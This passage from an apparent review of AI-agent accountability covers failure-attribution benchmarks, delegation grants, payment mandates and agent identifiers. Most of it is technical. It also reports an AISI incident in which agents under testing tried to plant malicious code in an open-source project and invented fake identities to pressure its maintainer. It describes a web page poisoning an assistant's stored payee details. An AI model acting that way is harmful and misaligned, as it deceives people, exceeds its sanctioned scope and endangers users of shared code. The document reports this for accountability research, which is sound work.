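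The cryptography adds little delay. Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and verifying one took about 0.08, though these figures exclude the time a second model takes to score the parents.

For payments, giving every recorded parent full weight seems safer than relying on a judge's scores, because a false alarm usually leads to one extra question, while a missed label can lose the whole payment. Scoring makes more sense where a mistake is easy to undo. But Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests for approval lead to fatigue, and the household has already approved twenty bills without comment. The household would be more likely to notice the problem if the assistant asked, "This account number comes from a web page and differs from the one on the invoice. Pay it anyway?" The software can use the parent links in each entry to ask that question.

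## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

An operator can use the parent links between entries to find every agent that handled the wrong account number, but not to tell which of them should have got it right. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a multi-agent task to fail. Engineers usually do this by reading logs, which is slow, so researchers have been trying to automate it since 2025.

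### Why a team is harder to debug than one agent

Errors travel between agents in messages, so the agent that produces the wrong result may only be repeating what it was told. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and whichever agent wrote the final answer faithfully copied the wrong pair from its input.

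Delegation adds a second difficulty, because an agent can do exactly what another agent asked and still contribute to the failure if the request left out a requirement. Shared memory adds a third, because several agents may write to one store and a consolidation step may then merge their notes. The merged item has several authors, but a log of the final write shows only one. If there are no logs, a hidden mark in the text can at best identify what produced the final wording.

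Xiong and colleagues point out that repetition can also make a claim look better supported than it is. If a researcher's wrong number appears in a colleague's message, in the planner's notes and in the shared store, a later agent sees three sources where there is only one.

*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a group can mislead one of its members. Its benchmark, ManBench, tests 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answers alone. Then five other agents argue for the same wrong answer: one proposes it, one invents supporting details, one agrees, one poses as an expert, and one expresses doubt before agreeing. The model then answers again, given a short summary of the discussion instead of the full text. Qwen3-235B gave wrong answers to 56.85% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, compared with 1.67%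 for GPT-5.

These figures are inconsistent with the error rates in the same paper. GPT-5 answered 17.6% of all questions wrongly when alone and 39.3% after the discussion and summary. It must therefore have changed from a right answer to a wrong one on at least 21.7% of all questions, or about 26% of those it had first answered correctly. The same calculation gives at least 62% for Qwen3-235B. Whichever table is right, the discussion misled Qwen3-235B on more than half of the questions it had first answered correctly, but GPT-5's apparent resistance is doubtful.

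The summary does not attribute its conclusion to any agent. An investigator would have to read the whole discussion to find that five agents supported it, all working from the same script.

### Two definitions of the responsible step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the benchmark Who&When and the definition that most later work uses. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let everything after it adjust. Call the result fix(τ, t). The mistake is decisive if the correction turns failure into success, and the responsible step of a failed run is the earliest decisive mistake:

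t* = min { t : Z(fix(τ, t)) = 0 }

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different definition for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, which one can write as

t† = min { t : Z(τ′) = 1 for every run τ′ that begins with the first t steps of τ }

In both cases, the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

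Suppose the household's assistant uses a team of five agents, and the invoice shows the supplier's correct account number. The checker's job is to compare the number in each payment instruction with the one on the invoice, and there is no later check.

| Step | What happens | Would correcting a mistake here save the payment? | Can the team still save the payment afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lead agent asks for the supplier's bank details | There is no mistake | Yes |
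| 2 | The researcher copies a wrong number from a web page | Yes | Yes, if the checker notices |
| 3 | The writer puts the number into a payment instruction | There is no mistake, since the writer's job is to copy | Yes, if the checker notices |
| 4 | The checker approves the instruction | Yes | No |
| 5 | The payment agent sends the money | There is no mistake | No |

Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would prevent the failure. Under Who&When's definition, the earlier of these steps caused it, so the researcher is responsible. TraceElephant's definition picks the step at which the failure becomes inevitable. That is step 4, because the checker could still catch the error after step 2, so the checker is responsible.

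Taken literally, "every run" would almost never apply before the money was gone, because the payment agent might notice the problem by luck. Chen and colleagues avoid this by considering the agents' roles, counting a mistake as recoverable if a later agent is explicitly assigned to check for and correct it.

Both definitions have odd consequences. Under TraceElephant's, adding a careless checker to the team clears the researcher of responsibility, even though the researcher's work is the same. Under Who&When's, a checker that approves everything is almost never blamed, because there is nearly always an earlier mistake to correct. Who&When's definition suits an engineer who wants fewer wrong numbers to enter the system, and TraceElephant's suits one who wants fewer to get past the checker. Accuracy on one benchmark is a poor guide to accuracy on the other.

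### Assigning blame in a short pipeline

Attribution is easiest when every agent answers the same question and somebody knows the right answer. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied teams of three working through 673 multiple-choice questions. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the question with the planner's answer in view, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak tried eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in these roles. When the final answer is wrong, a program assigns the blame by a fixed rule:

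1. If the executor was right, the critic is to blame for spoiling the answer.
2. If the executor was wrong but the planner was right, the executor is to blame.
3. If both were wrong, the planner is to blame.

Barrak concludes that the planner matters most. On AGIEval, a set of exam questions, GPT-4o's answers as planner were wrong 40.5% of the time and Gemini's 7.4%. A bad first answer surely hurts, but the rule for assigning blame also makes this conclusion more likely. When all three agents are wrong, the planner gets the blame, even though the executor and the critic each had a chance to correct the answer. TraceElephant's definition would attribute the same failures to the critic.

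Barrak also counts how often an agent repairs a wrong answer or harms a right one. As executor, Claude repaired 10.0% and harmed 0.25%, while Gemini repaired 1.3%. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of AGIEval questions, so they seem to be shares of all the questions in that test, not only those that reached the executor with a wrong answer. If so, an executor that follows a weak planner can get a higher repair rate because it receives more wrong answers. Claude followed GPT-4o in one of its three pipelines as executor, and Gemini never did, so the gap between them may partly reflect which planners they followed.

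In 17 of 24 comparisons, pipelines with a structured handoff between agents were more accurate than pipelines that only passed the answer along. The largest gain was on programming questions, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. The blame rule can't explain these gains, because it needs the right answer and so can only run after the agents have finished. Barrak acknowledges that an operator usually has no answer key while the agents are working, and would need a substitute such as software tests or a second model.

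### Judging from the log alone

Most teams of agents don't produce output that a program can check at every step. Who&When consists of 184 logs of failed runs on questions that require web searches, files and several stages of reasoning. Of these, 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled for each question, and 58 from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that people designed. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, or about 27 minutes per log.

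Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a language model to do the same job:

- **All at once.** The model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this within that half until one step remains.

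The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, and some results were worse than random guessing. On the Magentic-One logs, no method identified the correct step in more than 8.8% of cases. A model that reads a log step by step may stop at an early mistake that another agent later corrects. In a binary search, a wrong choice at the start permanently rules out the correct step.

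### What each agent had read

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it had read. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible for at least 21% of the logs. TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs from three systems, including every agent's inputs and tool results. It also provides a description of each system's setup and the software needed to rerun it. The table shows how accuracy, in per cent, depended on what the judge could use. The judge was a software agent that could search the trace and was given the correct answer to the task.

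| Available to the judge | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54 | 17 |
| Outputs and system description | 56 | 19 |
| Outputs and inputs | 57 | 23 |
| Outputs, inputs and system description | 66 | 30 |
| All of these, plus replay | 67 | 33 |

Full traces raised the share of steps correctly identified from 17% to 30%, a relative increase that Chen and colleagues describe as a 76% gain. Seeing the agents' inputs helps more with finding the step than with finding the agent. This makes sense, because an agent's output can look wrong even when it follows properly from a bad input.

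Replay improved accuracy by only about three points. The method picks suspects from the trace and then reruns the system to test them, so replay can rule out a wrong suspect but is unlikely to find a step that wasn't on the list. When the method wasn't given the correct answer to the task, accuracy with replay fell to 60.6% for identifying the agent and 27.6% for identifying the step.

### Making failures whose cause is known

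Hand labelling is too slow to produce training data, so some researchers generate labelled failures automatically. *AgenTracer* (2025) collects runs from six agent systems. In failed runs, the software corrects individual steps to find the one whose correction leads to success. In successful runs, it inserts an error at one step (fault injection), and if the run then fails, that step is the decisive error. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures, which the team used to train a model as a judge.

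Aegis also relies on injection. It has more than 9,000 runs from six systems, according to *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026). A run can have several faulty agents, each with one of 14 kinds of error, but the labels don't identify steps.

Injecting errors assumes Who&When's view of responsibility, because the label always marks where the researchers put the error, even if a checker was later supposed to catch it.

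Jiang and colleagues trained ASCon, a model with fewer than 10 million parameters, tiny compared with language models, to score every agent and step. It links each step to the next and each agent to the one that acts after it. A step's score depends on the steps before it, which show what the agent had to work with, and the steps after it, which show what followed. It also depends on everything else the same agent did. On 790 test runs from an extended version of AgenTracer's data, ASCon found 81.0% of the agents and 63.3% of the steps that caused the failures, while AgenTracer's judge found 62.7% and 22.4%.

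On Who&When, without further training, ASCon's accuracy fell to 45.7% for agents and 20.1% for steps. A judge trained on Aegis did even worse, with its F1 score for faulty agents falling from 86.6 to 31.8. F1 penalises both missing faulty agents and blaming the wrong ones. Much of what these models had learned evidently applied only to the kind of data they were trained on.

ASCon's scores were still useful as hints. Adding them to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's prompt raised the share of failure-causing steps it found in Who&When from 22.3% to 43.5%, about twice what either achieved alone.

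### Following the error through the run

Other methods try to separate the original error from its consequences. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and works back through the steps whose outputs fed into it. It then goes forward and notes where each error first appears, where agents pass it on or alter it, and where it gets corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. Each search contributes at most two candidates, and a language model judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed, but EMFA doesn't rerun anything to check.

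Using GPT-4o, EMFA found the step that caused the failure in 32.8% of Who&When's Magentic-One logs and 50.0% of its logs from algorithm-assembled teams. The best earlier method in the comparison, CHIEF, which arranges the log into a causal graph, found it in 29.3% and 45.6%. There are only 58 Magentic-One logs, so the improvement on them amounts to two more logs. Without the search for loops, EMFA's accuracy on the algorithm-assembled teams fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

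BLADE examines the handoffs between agents. A model first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. For the most likely dependencies, it assesses whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully, passed on an existing error, repaired one or introduced a new one. The final judge receives these findings and the full log, and can override the findings.

Guo and colleagues found that the links between steps, without the judgements, gave mixed results. Adding the judgements raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four sets of runs. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues found no consistent gain when they replaced ASCon's simple links between neighbouring steps with dependencies inferred by a language model. For attribution, then, a provenance graph mainly shows where to look. A link from Braintree and Honolulu to Honolulu and Quincy shows where the second pair came from,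 but somebody still has to notice that the agent misread the first.

Better judge models account for much of the progress since Who&When appeared. With GPT-4o, the all-at-once method found the step that caused the failure in 5.2% of the Magentic-One logs and 15.9% of the other logs. With Jev, the model that BLADE uses, the same method found it in 24.1% and 50.0%. BLADE's own procedure raised these figures to 31.0% and 54.0%.

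### The best scores, and why some are too high

For each benchmark, the table gives the highest accuracy in these studies' main comparisons, as a percentage of runs. Jiang and colleagues report slightly higher figures for ASCon, 82.4% and 66.2%, in a separate test of its components. Who&When Pro is a newer, much larger benchmark related to Who&When. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers injected errors into successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed.

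| Benchmark | How the failures arose | Runs | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Magentic-One | Naturally | 58 | 74.1 (EMFA) | 32.8 (EMFA) |
| Who&When, algorithm-assembled teams | Naturally | 126 | 68.8 (CHIEF) | 54.0 (BLADE) |
| TraceElephant, with the right answer | Naturally | 220 | 66.7 (replay) | 33.3 (replay) |
| AgenTracer's data, extended | Naturally and by injection | 790 | 81.0 (ASCon) | 63.3 (ASCon) |
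| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | By injection | 811 | 84.0 (BLADE) | 80.9 (BLADE) |

The first and last rows concern the same agent system, but BLADE found 31.0% of the steps when the failures were natural and 80.9% when researchers had injected them. Length explains part of the difference. The natural logs have up to 130 steps, while most of the injected runs are short, and BLADE's accuracy fell to 56.1% on injected runs with more than seven agent steps.

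Natural failures also contain more errors that don't decide the outcome. Of the decisions that BLADE found had introduced an error, 59.5% were decisive in the injected Magentic-One runs, but only 11.9% were in the natural failures of Who&When.

Injection can also leave traces that reveal the faulty step. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs from ALFAgent, a part of Who&When Pro in which an agent plays a text game. Because of how each run was resumed after the injection, the agent's written reasoning stops at the faulty step. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, but ignores the content of the reasoning, is right 99.7% of the time. A simple classifier that looks at the words of each step in isolation found the faulty step in all 311 runs.

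Judges trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, leaving the error unchanged, and the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. GPT-4.1, without this training, scored only 58.8% on the original runs but lost only about four points. A company choosing a judge by its benchmark score would therefore have picked one whose accuracy dropped much more when the reasoning was added.

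The mix of failures can also decide a ranking. On AFTraj, a benchmark with 108 injected and 55 natural failures, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads only the current turn each found 82 of the 163 faults. The classifier found 65.7% of the injected faults and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. (All the coding failures in this test were injected, so subject matter may explain some of the difference.)

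Aegis has a problem with its F1 scoring, because blaming every agent in every run earns 49.2, almost as much as GPT-4.1's 50.0. The two differ clearly only on a stricter measure, the share of runs in which exactly the right set of agents is named. GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% on it, and blaming everyone scored 1.5%.

Results on natural runs better indicate what someone investigating a real failure can expect. On these runs, the best methods find the right agent about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. They find the exact step about half the time in the logs of algorithm-assembled teams, and about a third of the time in TraceElephant and the Magentic-One logs. Like MemTrace's diagnoses of memory faults, these methods are accurate enough to guide an engineer but not to settle a dispute over one payment.

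### When experts disagree

People don't always agree on the correct label for a natural failure. Who&When's experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations and settled those by discussion. TraceElephant's annotators first worked independently, and their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Injection doesn't remove the problem entirely, since *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers.

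*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that this disagreement is legitimate. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure in 289 logs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who expects a web search first considers it a mistake when the agents start writing code, while another finds that approach acceptable. The paper keeps all the experts' answers and ranks the steps by how many experts marked them.

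They also argue that language models seem bad at attribution largely because benchmarks accept only one answer. When they sampled a model several times, it found many of the steps that different experts had marked. Accepting only one answer is probably part of the explanation, but missing information must also have caused many of the errors. In TraceElephant, accuracy on steps rose from 17% to 30% when the judge received more of the record, although the labels stayed the same.

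A ranked list of steps is useful to an engineer, who can look into several and fix more than one, but less useful in a dispute, where each party can pick the step that favours it.

### When no single agent is to blame

A search for one culprit can also go wrong when several mistakes combine, even if everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose the researcher supplies the wrong account number, and the payment agent has separately saved the same number and would have used it anyway. Correcting either mistake alone still leaves the payment wrong. If later steps change only as far as the correction requires, Who&When's definition identifies no decisive mistake. Leave-one-out tests of memory also fail when an outcome is over-determined in this way.

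Zhang and colleagues' wording partly avoids this, because they adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Correcting the researcher would then also correct the payment agent, so the researcher would count as responsible. But if an engineer fixed only the researcher, the next payment would still go to the same wrong account. Labels that allow several faulty agents, as in Aegis, describe such a case better.

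Some failures can't be attributed to any agent. MAST, the best-known classification of multi-agent failures, has 14 types, which *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) groups into problems with the specification, misalignment between agents, and problems with verifying the work. MAST is based on more than 1,600 runs. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), it shows that coordination breakdowns and poor system design do as much harm as the errors of individual models.

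The household's original team may be an example. It had a planning agent and a payment agent but no checker, and perhaps nobody had told either agent to compare the account number with the invoice, so each may have followed its instructions correctly. A judge that has to name an agent will still name one, and the operator may then rewrite that agent's instructions instead of adding the step the team needed.

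AgentFail, a later classification, allows for this by separating faults in an agent from faults in the workflow or the platform. A judge can make that distinction only if it knows how the designers intended the team to work, which a log of messages doesn't show. In TraceElephant, removing only the system description from the full record lowered accuracy at identifying the agent at fault from 66% to 57%. An operator should therefore keep each version of the workflow and of every agent's instructions with the logs, and let the judge answer that no agent was at fault. Responsibility then lies with the person or company that designed the workflow, which a list of agents doesn't identify.

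## Tracing an action back to the person who authorised it

The log of the household's payment shows which agent sent the money. The bank also needs to know whether anyone entitled to spend the household's money told the agent to send it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed unique agent identifiers partly for this reason. An identifier attached to a purchase, for example, could link the purchase to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that runs it.

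### How the trail gets lost

Often a bank can't tell that an agent was involved. If the household had given the assistant its online banking password, the bank would have recorded an ordinary login and transfer by its customer. The US standards agency NIST warned in August that people commonly share personal and work credentials with agents. NIST's *Back to the Future* explains that this practice undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show who took an action even if they deny it. The household couldn't prove that the assistant had made the payment, and a customer who regretted their own payment could blame an assistant.

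Access tokens let software use a service without the user's password, but many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. NIST notes that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. An operator that logs every tool call in full, as a good provenance record requires, may therefore also be storing usable credentials, and should remove them before saving the record.

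Actions are even harder to trace when agents work in teams. OAuth is the standard that lets an app read someone's calendar, for example, without their password. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an OAuth token can't link a sub-agent's activity to the agent that created it, or link one agent's activity across different services. If the planning agent passed its token to the payment agent, the bank would see a single client, and the payment agent would have every right the planning agent had.

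### A delegation chain, link by link

According to South and colleagues' *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a third party such as the bank should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has granted it the permissions it needs. The mechanism could be similar to the one calendar apps use.

The chain starts with the user. Someone in the household proves their identity to the bank, perhaps with a fingerprint on a phone, and keeps that credential to themselves.

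Each agent then gets its own identity and cryptographic key. Chan and colleagues' *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifying instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session, because an identifier for a whole model would cover all its users. An agent with persistent memory probably also needs a lasting identifier, to link the session that paid the wrong account to the one that read the web page.

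Next, the household signs a grant that names the planning agent's key and limits what the agent may do. The planning agent can pass part of this authority to the payment agent by signing a second, narrower grant.

| From | To | What it allows | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | Planning agent | Pay household bills of up to £900 each | 31 December |
| Planning agent | Payment agent | Pay one heating-oil invoice of £640 | Tonight |

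The second grant can allow only actions that the first allows (R₂ ⊆ R₁, where R₁ and R₂ are the sets of actions allowed by the first and second grants), and each later grant is limited in the same way by the one before it. The bank checks each signature and each limit. If the payment agent tried to send £2,000, the bank would refuse, even if the planning agent had asked for it.

These checks can't ensure that the limits are sensible. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review published in November, notes that cryptography can stop an onward grant from adding permissions, but that a model may have chosen the scope in the first place. A payment of £640 to the wrong account fits both grants in the table, because neither specifies the account.

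A limit on each payment also doesn't cap the total, since ten bills of £900 would all pass. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that reserves money against both a per-payment and an overall limit before it issues a single-use credential. It makes the reservation in one indivisible step, so two agents working at the same time can't both spend the last £900.

Finally, the bank has to check whether any grant in the chain has been revoked, because a signature still verifies after the household has changed its mind. If the household cancels the planning agent's grant, the payment agent's grant should end too. But the household's tax agent might have separately authorised the payment agent to pay tax bills. The review describes a system called VERA, which lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent path of authorisation remains valid.

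### Permissions that outlive their purpose

An agent with memory can act on a permission that nobody granted. Suppose the household goes away in March and tells its assistant, "Pay the builder's invoices without asking while we're away." The assistant stores "User allows the builder's invoices to be paid without asking," which leaves out the time limit. The household returns in April and forgets the instruction. In June the builder sends a disputed invoice, and the assistant pays it.

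Apart from the missing time limit, the memory item accurately records what the household said. Its source is also genuine, so an investigator could trace the payment to an instruction that a user did give but no longer wanted followed. If the assistant has general permission to pay bills, the bank has no reason to refuse the payment.

A safer design would store the permission as a signed grant with an end date, outside the memory that the model rewrites. The memory item could point to the grant, and the payment software would check the grant directly. *Provable Authority* describes a similar design for organisations, which looks up an agent's authority in a versioned record each time someone relies on that authority. The same record covers human delegates.

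Short expiry dates lead to more requests for approval, which increases approval fatigue. NIST points out that reflexive approvals also weaken the accountability they are supposed to provide. The household's twenty approvals, for example, may show trust in the assistant or only habit. If the assistant asked less often, but always when the payee or the amount was unusual, each approval would be stronger evidence.

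### What NIST and Agent2Agent provide

These ideas are still some way from routine use. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) sets out NIST's plan for a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Its questions include how to handle authority delegated "on behalf of" someone and how to bind an agent's actions to a human authorisation. It also proposes tracking where prompts and input data came from, so that software can take their origin into account before an agent acts. According to the notice for Galluzzo's talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the paper drew over 600 responses and the demonstration was still being planned in November.

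According to NIST, many of the tools businesses need already exist, including short-lived tokens with a narrow scope. Transaction Tokens, a specification under development, would carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents. Tracing is harder with consumer agents, because a shop has little control over how a stranger's agent identifies itself. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage.

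Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents built by different companies exchange tasks. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes it and lists the credentials it requires. An early version of A2A requires the receiving server to authenticate every request, but leaves the two parties to arrange the credentials outside the protocol. Version 1.0 added a way to verify signatures on agent cards (Agentic Portal, *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*). A signed card can show who published the description, but it doesn't establish that the agent may spend a particular household's money. Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, likewise stresses that an agent card is not an authorisation decision.

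### A signed mandate for the heating oil

Payments have the most specific rules so far. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance. Under AP2, a mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes purchases the user approves directly from those an agent completes while the user is absent. Visa also has a protocol that authenticates agents to merchants, and OpenAI and Stripe have one for agent checkouts.

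The household originally paid by plain bank transfer. If the supplier instead sold oil through an online checkout that supports AP2, the purchase would go as follows.

1. The assistant drafts an "open" mandate, such as heating oil from this supplier for up to £900 by 30 November. It includes the assistant's public key.
2. The household reads and approves the mandate on a trusted screen, which has to run on ordinary software with no language model involved.
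3. The supplier signs a checkout for 1,000 litres at £640.
4. The assistant signs "closed" mandates for this purchase and its payment. A hash ties both to the supplier's checkout.
5. The supplier checks the purchase against the household's limits. The company that provides the payment credentials, perhaps the household's bank, does the same for the payment.
6. The supplier returns a receipt for the checkout, and its payment processor returns one for the payment.

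The supplier's own signed checkout contradicts any later claim by the supplier that the household ordered 1,500 litres. If the household denies authorising any purchase, it has to explain the open mandate.

The fraud is harder to detect from the signatures, because they could all be valid. Suppose the web page had led the assistant to store a link to a fraudster's checkout under the supplier's name. The assistant drafts the mandate, so it could enter the fraudster as the payee. The household would see a familiar name and approve, and the fraudster would sign a genuine checkout of its own.

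| Dispute | Do the mandates and receipts settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did the household approve a purchase within these limits? | Yes, if the household's own credential signed the mandate |
| Did the purchase match what the seller offered? | Yes |
| Was the seller the household's real supplier? | No, unless somebody verified the seller's identity independently |
| Why did the assistant choose this seller? | No, this needs the lineage of the memory item |
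| Which agent in the team made the choice? | No, AP2 doesn't yet cover delegation between shopping agents |
| Who bears the loss? | No, AP2 leaves the resolution of disputes to others |

In the fraud case, the mandate could hurt the household, because it proves that somebody approved a payment to the fraudster. If the household had taken the payee from an old bill and fixed it in the mandate, the same checks would have stopped the purchase. A mandate is only as reliable as the source of its details, and a bad memory can supply the wrong ones before anyone signs.

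The condition in the table's first row matters because AP2 also accepts mandates that an agent provider on a trusted list vouches for. In that case, the evidence of the household's consent would come from the assistant's operator, which has its own interest in the outcome.

Reuse is another weak point. The rules forbid a shopping agent to present another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous one. This is meant to prevent several purchases on one approval, but it depends on the agent obeying the rule, and the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues that would enforce single use when several requests run at once.

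The software company Lumar (2026) found early pilots of AP2 in July but no verified production use by third parties, so there is no record yet of how these mandates fare in real disputes.

### When agents meet strangers

The household, its bank and the assistant's operator have contracts with one another, but many people affected by an agent have no relationship with whoever runs it. Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources out of NIST's first project.

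An incident at AISI in July illustrates the problem. AISI was testing AI agents' hacking abilities, with internet access on and some safety filters off, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Agents had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and had created fake online identities to press its maintainer to approve the code (Dunton, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, 2026). AISI's follow-up in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pursued the attack.

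Messages from accounts like these look to a maintainer as if they come from several people. The accounts don't show that an agent is behind them or which organisation could switch it off. In this case, the operator itself noticed and disclosed the problem. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, includes coordination with affected parties among its ten voluntary practices. That coordination helps the maintainer only after the operator has found the incident. A maintainer who finds it first needs a way to trace the account to the operator.

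An identifier that the agent attaches by choice wouldn't link its actions to the person who authorised them, since an agent that invents people has no reason to label them. The operator's network could add the identifier to all outgoing traffic, outside the agent's control, or the website could refuse accounts without one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* observes that services which deal only with agents could require identifiers fairly easily, while those that also deal with people would find it harder. A code-sharing website has both kinds of user, so to keep out unlabelled agents it might have to make people prove that they are human.

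### Privacy, and identifiers that open only on cause

Identifiers can threaten a user's anonymity. A household's assistant may deal with a pharmacy, a lawyer and a political party in the same week. If it used the same identifier with all three, they could combine their records. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) formalises how an agent's partial identities in separate domains accumulate into a global view of the agent. For a personal assistant, this would come close to a global view of its user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users.

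One response is to reveal less information. *Visibility into AI Agents* allows for identifiers that appear only on selected outputs, are visible only to certain parties, or show only that an agent was involved. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted where an AI system could have a large impact, such as when it makes financial transactions or contacts real people. AP2 also limits what each party learns. The merchant receives the mandate for the purchase, and the payment provider receives a separate one that refers to the checkout by its hash.

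Pseudonyms that someone can open on cause go further. An issuer checks who is responsible for an agent and assigns that person or organisation a secret number k. For each service s, it computes a pseudonym

p = H(k ‖ s)

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins the two values. The pharmacy and the political party would see different pseudonyms and, without k, couldn't match them. But several fake accounts on one code-sharing website would all have the same pseudonym, so the maintainer could see that they belonged together. With evidence of harm, the maintainer could ask the issuer to reveal who was behind them. Two separate bodies could each hold part of the information needed, so that neither could identify anyone alone.

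The scheme depends on who decides what counts as cause to reveal an identity. Requiring a court order sets a high standard but may take months, while a lower threshold would let a company unmask its critics. A government could also force an issuer within its borders to reveal the people behind pseudonyms for political reasons. Criminals could register under stolen identities, or avoid registering by running a downloaded model on their own computers. Services would then have to choose between admitting unregistered agents and excluding everyone who wants to stay anonymous.

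This objection is mostly weak for payments, because banks already have to identify their customers, and an identifier for the household's agent would tell the bank little more about the household. It is much stronger for reading and speaking publicly, which people can now often do without giving a name. A sensible rule would require traceable identifiers for agents that move money or sign contracts, and accept a weaker label elsewhere. The maintainer's case falls in between, because submitting code is a form of public speech, but the code may end up running on thousands of other people's machines.

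## Assigning responsibility to people and organisations

A household can use a verified chain of delegation to identify the companies behind its assistant, but the chain doesn't show how to divide the loss among them. One company operates the assistant, another may supply its memory software, and a third may have developed the model. Hu and colleagues propose a formula that would use provenance to assign each company a share of responsibility. Courts and regulators usually ask instead who has to answer for an outcome, and apply rules about who pays.

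### A formula for shares

Hu and colleagues link software to people by assigning each component to the party that developed, deployed or maintained it. The formula starts from a party's causal contribution, κ, which is how much the probability of the harm falls in a replay that neutralises that party's decisions.

A contribution counts only if the party could have foreseen the harm. The standard is what a reasonably informed actor in the same role should have anticipated, so a company can't escape by skipping its safety assessment and then pleading ignorance. Party p's share of responsibility, ρ(p), follows from two conditions:

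ρ(p) = c × κ(p) if p could have foreseen the harm, and 0 if not

sum of all the parties' shares + ρ_inst = 1

Here c is the same constant for every party, and ρ_inst is a remainder borne by institutions, such as regulators and standards bodies, that had the power to close the gap in accountability and failed to. A third condition, non-evasion, gives a share above zero to everyone who contributed to a harm they could have foreseen.

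Suppose the household's payment was certain to go wrong, given how events unfolded. Replays neutralise the decisions of the assistant's operator, then its memory supplier, then a business directory that listed the false bank details. The directory could not have foreseen that an assistant would store the details and use them to make a payment weeks later.

| Party | Chance of harm without its decisions | κ | Foreseeable? | Share if c = 1 | Share if c = 1.25 | Share if c = 0.5 |
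|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Memory supplier | 0.7 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.15 |
| Directory | 0.8 | 0.2 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Institutions | – | – | – | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

Every column meets all the conditions, although the natural reading is c = 1, which leaves the directory's 0.2 to the institutions. The operator always bears five-thirds as much as the supplier, but the institutions could bear anything from nothing to almost everything. Requiring the shares to sum to one does not make the proportions precise, although Hu and colleagues think it does, because they define the institutions' share as whatever the other shares leave over. That leaves one equation for two unknowns.

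The contributions in this example add up to one only because of the numbers chosen. If avoiding either the operator's mistake or the supplier's would have made the payment safe, each has a contribution of 1 and the total is 2. Setting c = 1 would then give the institutions a share of −1, so c has to change from case to case.

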